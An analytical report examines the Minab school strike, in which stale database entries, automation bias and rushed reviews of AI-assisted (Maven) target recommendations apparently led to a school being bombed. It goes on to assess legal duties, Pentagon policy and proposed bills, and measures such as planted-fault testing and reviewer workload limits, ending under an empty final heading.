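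The shortage of skilled people goes back further. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

These explanations are compatible. The old database entry made the school look like a target, most of the staff who might have corrected it had left, and a hurried review may have removed the last chance to catch the error. The explanations differ on how much the final days mattered. If the entry would have passed even an unhurried review, speed made little difference.

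Hegseth's general assurance that a person makes the decision doesn't help to choose between them. The assurance may be true, but a person can make the final decision about a "naval facility" without learning that it is a school. When reporters asked whether AI had a role in the Minab strike, Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation.

### What would a reviewer have needed to see?

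More time would have helped at only some of the steps. The table lists what could have exposed the error at each step.

| Step | Evidence that would have exposed the error | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the database | The analyst's note of 2019 | Not by itself, since staff had years but the note was in a separate tool |
| Developing the target | A public map, the school's website, or the walls and playground in an image | Yes, if the developer looked outside the database |
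| Comparing the target with the no-strike list | An entry for the school | Only if the list contained one, which is not public |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | The note of 2019 or a fresh study of the images | Probably, if Central Command asked for it |
| Reviewing the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike | A recent image next to an older one, or a web search | Yes, perhaps only a few minutes |
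| The commander's approval | The age of the images and of the last real check | Very little, unless the commander sent the target back |

The best chance to catch the error was probably during target development, when staff had months or years and could have consulted several independent sources. The last good chance was the review in the final two days. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information and no older and newer images to compare had little reason to doubt that the area was military. They could have studied the file for an hour and still concluded that it was.

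Repeated reviews may even have made the entry seem more reliable than it was. Under the checking rule, reviewers would see little reason to recheck a building that several colleagues had already reviewed. But if those colleagues had all relied on the same database entry, their agreement added almost no evidence that it was correct.

The useful check, comparing two images and searching a public map, was short. If it took ten minutes per target and Central Command had to check 1,000 targets in the last two days before the war, the work would take 167 hours. Seven people could do it in two 12-hour shifts each. Checking 3,000 candidates in the same time would take 21 people.

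Some errors would still get through. If one target in 100 had become a school, a clinic or something else civilian, the list of 1,000 would contain ten such sites. People in the baggage-screening experiment missed 30 per cent of objects this rare, and at that rate the reviewers would miss three of the ten. Playgrounds are probably easier to spot than tools in a cluttered suitcase, but reviewers who have just looked at 80 real bases may expect the next picture to show another one.

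### Did a flood of targets cause the mistake?

Alert flooding plausibly contributed to the Minab strike, but nobody has shown that it did. Showing it would require evidence that reviewers had more targets than they could check, that this led them to skip or shorten a check on the school, and that a proper check would have found the error. Public evidence supports the last point fairly well, because a simple search would have been enough. There is almost no evidence that overload led reviewers to skip or shorten the check, beyond the officials' phrase about compressed timelines.

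There is some evidence on the first. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* relays a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. Each target came with large amounts of intelligence, some of it several years old. There were more than 1,000 strikes on the first day, and Central Command had fewer civilian-harm specialists than a year earlier. All of this would have increased the load on the specialists who remained.

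Flooding is less likely to be the main cause because the database was wrong for years before the rush began, and staff overlooked the building several times in that period. It is unclear whether officials added the school to the list in the final weeks, but it had more likely been there for a long time because it was once part of a known base. Stale data and poor connections between databases are therefore the best-supported explanation, and they would have endangered the school in a much smaller campaign too.

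A flood of new targets could still have led staff to neglect an old one. With hundreds of unfamiliar locations to examine, they would tend to spend their time on those and not recheck targets that earlier reviewers had approved. The school would then have received the least attention in the weeks when a second look mattered most. This is the most credible way flooding could have contributed, though it does not appear in any published account.

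## What do the rules on human control require, and can a signature satisfy them?

Whether or not a flood of new targets led staff to neglect the school in Minab, the general law of armed conflict required them to check what the building was. A signature alone does not fulfil that duty. Most policies and bills written specifically for military AI are weaker on this point, because they require a person's judgement, oversight or approval without ensuring that the person has time to examine anything.

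### "Everything feasible"

*AI, international law, and the Minab test* explains that no legal rule deals specifically with AI in targeting, so the general rules apply. The most relevant is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and they must take "constant care" to spare civilians. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the duty to verify is also customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

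"Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances. The legal researcher Natali Gbele writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that what is feasible depends on the information, time and technical means available. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide is therefore required to check less than a staff with a month. Article 57 does not specify how many minutes either must spend checking.

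This flexibility is a problem when the attacker sets the pace of strikes. If the invented headquarters decides to strike 600 targets in a day, its five reviewers have six minutes for each. If "feasible" means whatever fits into six minutes, a commander can reduce the duty by planning more strikes. The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap* argues that lawyers have always interpreted "feasible" in terms of the time a human commander needs, and that no legal framework has yet adapted the word to recommendations made at machine speed.

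The gap is probably smaller than that. Article 57 binds the people who plan attacks as well as the person who signs, so it also covers the decision to strike 600 targets in one day. Suppose 400 are fixed sites and 200 are mobile. At ten minutes each, checking the mobile targets takes 2,000 of the 3,600 reviewer-minutes, which leaves time to check 160 fixed sites that day. The other 240 could wait a day or two unless there was a military reason to hit them at once.

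Sometimes there is a military reason to strike quickly. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said that what is feasible depends partly on "humanitarian and military considerations", and an opening attack on air defences works best if it hits everything before the crews can move. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that the story is about "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". But the reason for speed has to apply to the particular target, and a general wish to raise the daily total of strikes would be a poor reason.

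In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal took a view more favourable to fast campaigns. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets, but that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are inadequate. A campaign that chose 99 per cent of its targets correctly might pass that test, even though the same error rate across the 13,000 targets in Iran would mean 130 wrong strikes. The committee was advising on whether to open a criminal investigation, so its test is a poor guide to whether a state did everything feasible before a particular strike.

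### The duty applied to Minab

Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for Just Security, separates two possible violations. Attacking a school breaks the rule against targeting civilian objects, although in the American view a reasonable, good-faith belief is enough to comply. Failing to verify the target is a separate violation. The building was a stationary target, the data were years old and unclassified satellite images showed the change. Orenstein finds these facts "difficult to reconcile" with a duty to do everything feasible. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) also treats the old data and the lack of a cross-check as a failure to take precautions.

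The argument is strong because it does not depend on how many minutes the last reviewer had. The building could not move, and staff had years to check it. Orenstein wrote in March, before reports that an American analyst had flagged the school in 2019. Those reports strengthen the case against the United States as a state, since its own staff held the information. They do less to incriminate any one officer, who may have had no way of seeing the analyst's note.

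American doctrine requires targeting staff to check a label they take from a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the label, but Orenstein writes that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander all shared the duty to verify it. He concedes that a lawyer who reviewed the same outdated file would not have found the error. Signatures from all of them would not prove that anyone had verified the target.

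The duty of constant care may also have applied after the first explosion. Three missiles struck the compound, and according to accounts Orenstein cites, the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the surviving children. If officers could see the result of the first strike before releasing the other missiles, they should have reassessed the target. Orenstein thinks it would also raise a serious concern if they had programmed all three in advance, with no reassessment.

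Lawyers disagree about how much AI changes the analysis. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities for verification. That may be right, but no public evidence establishes that Maven's handling of this target deprived reviewers of a chance to verify it. Gbele argues more generally, whatever happened in this case, that commanders who rely on a decision support system must verify the system as well as the target, and that having a human decision-maker present is not enough to meet this duty. No commander can test Maven's models alone on the eve of a war, so in practice the organisation that buys and tests the software would do most of this work. A commander can still find out how old the data behind a recommendation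 are.

### Who answers for a wrong approval?

A state can violate Article 57 without anyone having committed a crime. Orenstein thinks a war crimes case over Minab would probably fail under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, because the statute covers "intentionally" attacking civilian objects. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the statute. The UN fact-finding mission nevertheless accused the United States of a war crime, and its investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly.

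Part of the disagreement is about the mental state the law requires. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness, but not negligence, is enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, notes that calling the strike a mistake has rhetorical value, but this leaves open what kind of mistake it was. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

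New facts could show that what looks like negligence was recklessness. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV is owned by the Iranian state and has an obvious interest in the story. If the report is accurate, someone approved targets despite an explicit warning that they needed checking, and lack of time would be a much weaker excuse. Trumbull's *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) argues that this law cannot give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. In this case, much depends on what people in the chain knew, and the Pentagon holds that information.

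Prosecuting a commander for the acts of subordinates would also be difficult. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he "should have known" of the violation. Orenstein writes that the commander must have known of it or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the Statute's test for civilian superiors. Prosecution would probably still be difficult, as Orenstein concludes, because a commander can answer only for crimes that subordinates committed, and there may have been no crime if everybody relied in good faith on a bad label.

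Similarly, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the committee that reviewed the bombing campaign advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also advised against pursuing senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information. Orenstein compares this case with Minab because the Americans had reportedly used an outdated map.

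Orenstein thinks a charge of dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. They would not have to show that the person meant to hit a school. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update the database.

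### How far does Directive 3000.09 reach?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest published version is from January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN experts, the US government called the term flexible and said that no fixed level of judgement suits every context. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop to approve each shot. British policy uses a similarly open phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove.

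The directive has limited reach over decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, as long as the operator selects what to attack. Target-recognition software built into an armed drone would fit that definition, but Maven fits it poorly because it works in a headquarters, draws on many databases and can pair a target with many different weapons. The directive defines a weapon system as weapons with "all related equipment", so a lawyer could argue that Maven is covered. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. Even if Maven counted as semi-autonomous, it would not need the senior-level review that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons.

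NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive covers guided missiles and drones in detail but lacks specific testing protocols for AI. A Pentagon official told the outlet that a human is always in the loop. That may be current practice, but the directive does not guarantee it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum does not specify what should happen to the wording on human judgement. It makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that clause concerns the privacy and civil liberties of Americans, not the safety of civilians near a target.

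The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a framework that barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This restriction was one of the few American rules aimed directly at decision support.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the new directive would prevent harm from autonomous weapons. Tsotniashvili, an expert it quotes, thinks ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". The ambiguity may also have a legitimate reason, since a single standard has to cover both a ship under missile attack and a bombing plan that took years to prepare. The directive could still require each command to define in writing what "appropriate"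 means for a given mission.

### What states have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They pledge to train the people who use these systems or approve their use to understand the technology's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to addressing careless approval, but it is not legally binding. Training may also be only a partial remedy, since it reduced commission errors but not omission errors among the students in Skitka's study.

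A UN group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting a "rolling text" on lethal autonomous weapons, which its chair revises as talks proceed. The draft includes measures against automation bias among operators and limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of operation. It covers systems that identify or select targets and attack them without human intervention in those tasks. That description excludes strikes in which an officer approves Maven's recommendations, so the measures against automation bias would not apply to an officer approving hundreds of targets a day.

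In September 2025, Brazil delivered a joint statement in which 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The group works by consensus, so those states could not start negotiations on their own. That December, more than 150 states voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the group to complete its work with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, and any treaty would still need to be negotiated and ratified.

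The General Assembly addressed military AI beyond autonomous weapons in a separate resolution in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to these systems and encouraged states to discuss the risks, but did not set a standard for approving a target.

### What Congress is considering

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, covers more than the directive. It applies to any use of force "involving" an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". The bill does not define the second term, but the ordinary meaning would include Maven. Its sponsors include the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Tom Barrett, and it went to the Armed Services Committee on 16 July.

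Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes the aim as ensuring that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The proposal's wording is looser, since it would require the Pentagon to ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses. Any one of the three would be enough, and oversight could mean only a human on the loop.

For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with a source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". A partly AI-generated source would qualify, and so would a database entry typed in by hand years ago. The text does not require the source to be recent or independent of the source used for the recommendation.

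The bill would exempt missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons. The exemption reflects the lack of time in a mass attack, but it would also remove all the bill's safeguards from Patriot, despite the system's friendly-fire record in 2003. Among them is the procedure the Pentagon would otherwise have to apply to identify who was responsible for authorising force.

A year after the bill became law, the Pentagon would have to report how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Congress could use the report to see how often reviewers had stopped wrong strikes, but only if it counted those separately from lawful strikes that reviewers had slowed down.

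The annual defence bill is a more likely route into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's version, finished in June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and they would have to receive adequate monitoring data. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and maintain a repository of failures and near misses. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

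The House committee's version is less specific and has the Pentagon revise its own directive. Congress was still weighing additions to the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, so neither committee's text was yet law. Enforcement is also a worry, because the Senate version relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to ensure that systems work as intended, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

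Separate bills contain stronger provisions. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and require detailed records of how targets were selected, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would have the testing office publish benchmarks for how well people and machines perform as a team. Testers could use these to measure what approval adds, by comparing the software's errors with those that remain after people review its output. The Senate committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill.

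On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio reported that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to ensure control. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other research institutions. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the people who run the approval process did not have to explain how it works.

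### The same test for each text

None of these texts sets a minimum time for a check or a maximum number of targets per reviewer. They differ on whether they cover decision support, what the approver must know, and what records would show that the approver sometimes refuses.

| Text | Covers decision support? | Information or preparation required | Record of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, in any attack | Everything feasible to verify the target | Not required |
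| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Mostly not | Clear feedback on what the weapon system is doing | Not required |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Training on the system's limits and automation bias | Not required |
| UN draft text | No | Measures against automation bias | Not required |
| House bill | Probably | For five years, a second source not made entirely by AI | One report on force "prevented or delayed" |
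| Senate committee's defence bill | Probably | Adequate monitoring data | Target-selection records and near misses, but not refusals as such |

A force could meet the directive's standard with a reviewer who approves 600 targets a day and has never rejected one. Under the House bill, the same reviewer would also have to consult a second source, though only briefly. Only Article 57 makes it unlawful in itself to approve a target without examining it, provided that a check was feasible. Outsiders usually learn whether anyone checked a target only after a strike has gone wrong, and mostly from the force that carried it out. States must investigate credible allegations of serious violations, as Orenstein points out, but that duty does not cover the thousands of approvals that nobody questions.

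### Reassurance and blame

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt software it would struggle to defend on its merits and answer critics by pointing to the person in charge. Hegseth's assurance that people make the decisions has the same effect if nobody asks how often those people reject a recommendation.

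The policies Green studied covered civilian government, and the West Point cadets, who resisted most wrong advice, suggest that his conclusion doesn't hold in every setting. But even if reviewers catch many errors, oversight can falsely reassure the public if nobody measures how many they miss. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use the system. None of the texts in the table clearly requires this for approving targets.

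In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The second Patriot shoot-down in 2003 fits the pattern, because the army board blamed the officer at the command post.

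The pattern is not universal. The Pentagon cleared the captain of the Vincennes, and the Belgrade committee recommended no prosecutions. In the military, the greater danger may be that nobody is held responsible for a wrong approval. The House bill would reduce that danger by naming the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It would not name whoever maintained the data, set the confidence threshold or built the model, so it could make it easier for investigators to blame the nearest operator, as Elish describes. The military ethicist Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that developers bear responsibility for the actions of the AI systems they create.

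### Broad standards and limits set in advance

Defenders of the present rules reply that responsibility is already clear. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed it with the operator and the chain of command. That establishes who is accountable in principle, but it does not give an overloaded reviewer more time. The Belgrade and Minab cases also show how hard it is to hold anyone to account when the error came from another agency's data.

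The fullest reply is *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Eric Wesley, a retired American general, and Aaron Poynton, a defence technology executive with a commercial interest in the subject. They argue that a click in the final second may be a "ritual", and that the judgement that matters can come earlier. For example, a commander could let an autonomous system attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour after setting the area, rules of engagement, target types, confidence threshold and abort procedures. The system would record every action. Wesley and Poynton think such limits may control force better than a tired operator approving each shot.

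They cite a comparison by John Murray, a retired general who led Army Futures Command. The army could judge a tank gunner ready for battle if he identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. If those rates held for the imaginary town, where 950 of 1,000 vehicles are not launchers, the gunner would wrongly flag 190 of them and the algorithm about 11. That difference would outweigh almost anything a hurried approver could add. But army analysts beat Maven in the tests reported in 2024, so either humans or algorithms can be more accurate, depending on the task.

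Limits set in advance can also fail to protect civilians if they are too permissive or rely on wrong information. In Gaza, according to the intelligence officers, commanders set permissive limits on civilian deaths in advance. In Minab, a system confined to listed military sites would have treated the school as a permitted target because the list was wrong. Wesley and Poynton partly accept this, and want the strongest requirements for direct human review in populated areas and wherever a system selects people as targets.

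## What would make human approval a real check?

Direct review protects people in a populated area only if the reviewers catch mistakes, and no armed force appears to have published how often they do. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI-governance researcher, told Congress at the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Oliverio. A force could add several safeguards, but most of them address only one cause of careless approval, so it should first find out what its reviewers miss.

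### Approval rates and planted mistakes

The easiest statistic to collect is the share of recommendations that reviewers approve, but it reveals almost nothing about quality. Suppose 30 of the invented headquarters' 600 daily recommendations are wrong, and compare four possible review teams:

| Team | Approval rate | Wrong approvals | Valid targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every mistake | 95% | 0 | 0 |
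| Rejects 30 at random | 95% | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Rejects nothing | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects anything slightly doubtful | 80% | 6 | 96 |

The first two teams have the same approval rate, but one stops every wrong strike and the other stops almost none. A minimum refusal rate would not help, because the second team could meet it by refusing strikes at random.

Airport security has a better way to measure whether screeners catch threats. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns right after responding that the threat was fictional. Supervisors know how many threats the software inserted, so they can calculate what share the screener caught. A targeting staff could do the same with recommendations it knows to be wrong, such as a crane lorry labelled "launcher" or a barracks that became a clinic last year.

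Suppose reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted faults. Their true detection rate is probably near 62 per cent, but luck affects any sample of 100. The usual margin for a 95 per cent confidence interval is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.095

The detection rate is therefore roughly between 52 and 72 per cent. If the system made 30 wrong recommendations a day, reviewers would approve about eight to 14 of them. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points either way would take about 360 planted faults.

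Running the test on quiet and busy days would also show whether alert flooding makes reviewers miss more faults. If reviewers caught 80 per cent of planted faults on quiet days and 40 per cent on busy ones, the commander would have good evidence of a workload problem. If they caught 40 per cent on both, hiring more reviewers would probably do little to improve detection.

Testing staff with planted faults may also improve their performance. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, helped people find rare targets afterwards. It is unknown whether a few planted faults a day would do the same for targeting staff.

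Testing reviewers with planted faults would take little time. At six minutes each, 100 faults take ten hours, which a headquarters could spread over a month. Safety is a bigger concern, since a fictional target must never reach an aircrew. The software would have to block planted cases from leaving the review stage, whatever the reviewer decided. The faults also have to resemble real ones, because a team that catches 95 per cent of crudely wrong labels may still fail to notice that a former base is now a school. The staff should mix in difficult recommendations that they know to be correct, because otherwise a team could score perfectly by rejecting everything odd.

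### Fewer recommendations per reviewer

A limit on workload addresses flooding directly. American laboratories that screen cervical smears have had one for decades. After newspapers reported that overworked technicians were missing cervical cancers, Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to a limit of 100 slides per person in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. A technician who reads 100 slides in eight hours has an average of just under five minutes for each. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the smears that technicians judge normal.

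A headquarters that wanted ten-minute checks could allow each reviewer 72 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, or fewer with breaks. Recommendations above the limit would wait or lapse. At 600 recommendations a day, rechecking a tenth of approvals before the strikes would take roughly one more person. No published trial has tested such a limit on targeting staff, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on other kinds of inspection work.

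The main difficulty is finding skilled people. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, but having an account does not make someone a competent reviewer. In 2017, Shanahan could barely find people for targeting jobs. A commander who fills the posts with untrained staff would meet the limit but gain very little.

A limit also doesn't make permissive orders stricter. A cap of 72 a shift would barely have changed the 20-second checks done by B., the Israeli officer, because the rules required him only to confirm that the target was male.

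### More time for the doubtful cases

Sorting makes better use of the reviewers a force already has, and medicine provides unusually good evidence for it. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, reported in 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues used software to score mammograms for cancer risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. The sorted group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and radiologists found 244 cancers in it, compared with 203 in the other group. Radiologists in the sorted group also saw the software's marks on the images, so sorting alone may not explain the extra cancers found.

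In the invented headquarters, five reviewers have six minutes for each of 600 recommendations. If they find about a fifth of the remaining errors with each minute of checking, they approve 7.5 wrong recommendations a day. Suppose software can pick out 100 doubtful recommendations that contain 20 of the 30 mistakes. The reviewers can then spend about 14 minutes on each of those 100 and 4.4 minutes on each of the others, which reduces wrong approvals to about 4.4 a day with no extra staff.

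The gain depends on accurate sorting. If the "doubtful" hundred contain only their proportional share of mistakes, five, the same timetable results in about nine wrong approvals a day, more than under equal treatment.

At Minab, for example, a fixed building with a long-standing entry in the official database would probably have looked like one of the safest items on the list. Sorting by the software's confidence would then have taken time away from the target that most needed it. Better reasons to slow down would be the age of the data, the distance to the nearest homes, and the number of people at risk, since a mistake about an isolated radar kills fewer people than a mistake about a block of flats.

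### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees a yellow box labelled "launcher" starts by looking for a launcher. One remedy for this automation bias is to show the picture without the box and ask what is there.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI on replacing the most carbohydrate-heavy ingredient in a meal. One interface made people decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong advice, compared with interfaces that displayed the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that busy staff would try to get round them.

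Ujué Agudo and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2024, when they asked volunteers to judge defendants in imaginary criminal cases. Wrong advice reduced accuracy less when people saw it after making their own judgement than when they saw it before.

In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found more reason for caution when they studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it, which helps only if the answer is good.

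The method takes time on every recommendation, so it suits the doubtful or dangerous ones. Reviewers also need evidence to judge, which the people with the guessing robot lacked. At Minab the playground was visible, and a reviewer given a clear recent image with no label and asked "what is this building used for?" might well have noticed it.

### A source that does not share the mistake

Reviewers need confirmation from an independent source to catch bad data, because patience and scepticism alone cannot fix it. The House bill would require a second source not produced entirely by AI, but it is more important that the second source not repeat the first one's errors. A satellite image from yesterday could reveal an error in the target database, even if software does the comparison, while a human analyst's summary copied from that database would repeat the error.

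Someone has to gather this information before the rush begins, as the Pentagon's abandoned civilian-harm programme would have done. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. This is an informed guess, because the programme ended before anyone could test it in a campaign of this size.

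A second source can be wrong too. An enemy could add a fake school to a public map to protect a missile store, so a conflict between sources should send the target back for investigation rather than remove it automatically.

Telling staff that data are old may not be enough to make them look further. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says that CNN's three sources on the bypassed warnings said the bypass directly contributed to the Minab strike. Völkerrechtsblog repeats the explanation that the fast pace of the operation's early phase led to too little re-verification, and a hurried officer is especially likely to click past a warning.

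The stronger option is a hard stop, which blocks approval until someone completes the check. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested something close to this in two American hospitals, using an almost unavoidable alert to block doctors from prescribing two drugs that interact dangerously when taken together. Doctors complied with 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

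A targeting system would need a way to bypass the stop in similar emergencies. A senior officer could override it by giving a reason in writing, and the system could keep the record. If overrides became routine, the record would at least show which officers were responsible.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the first one misses. Two people who each independently detect 62 per cent of mistakes will together catch about 86 per cent (1 − 0.38 × 0.38). But if both rely on the same evidence, adding the second reviewer may double the force's workload while catching few additional mistakes.

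People sharing a task may also work less hard at it. Dietlind Cymek reported in 2018 that people who monitored an automated system alongside a partner checked it less and found fewer failures than people who monitored it alone. Skitka's pairs, who shared the same screen, did no better than students working alone.

Separating the reviewers would partly remedy both problems. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict and should start from different evidence, such as recent images if the first reads intercepted messages. A headquarters could reserve this kind of review for populated areas and require the two reviewers to settle any disagreement before the recommendation reaches the commander.

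### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has mostly chosen to improve the data and add more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Staff now use more open-source information about civilian activity near targets. Central Command has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

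These changes address the best-supported cause of the Minab mistake and may also correct a weakness in the old workflow. Albergotti describes a common practice in which reviewers who noticed an anomaly asked for computer vision to compare images pixel by pixel. Under that practice, a building that aroused no suspicion never got the comparison that could have revealed the change. Software can instead compare images of every planned target and give people the mismatches to investigate.

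A second AI system's ability to catch targeting errors depends on its data sources. Suppose ten of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, but the official database still lists them as military. A second system that takes its labels from the same database will confirm all ten, however good its model is. This could do harm, because reviewers may treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

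A system that compares new images with old ones could help staff find the sites that have changed. If it detects eight of the ten changed sites on a list of 1,000 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, it produces about 58 flags. Investigating each for ten minutes takes less than ten hours, which is little time for a list that long. But only about one flag in seven is right, so staff may start dismissing them as doctors dismiss drug alerts. The two missed sites also become harder to spot, because the absence of a flag reassures staff.

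Cymek and colleagues saw something like this reassurance in 2023. They asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. For half of them, a robot had apparently already marked the defects it found, but it had missed five. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those who thought they were working with the robot found 3.3.

Missing links between databases could still defeat the new checks. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one, according to The Decoder, and Maven cannot correct the official database. Unless a person updates the entry, a building that Maven flags today may still appear as a military site in the next planner's search. No results from the changes are public. Planting faults, especially old entries for buildings whose use has since changed, would be a good way to test them.

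### Training people to expect failure

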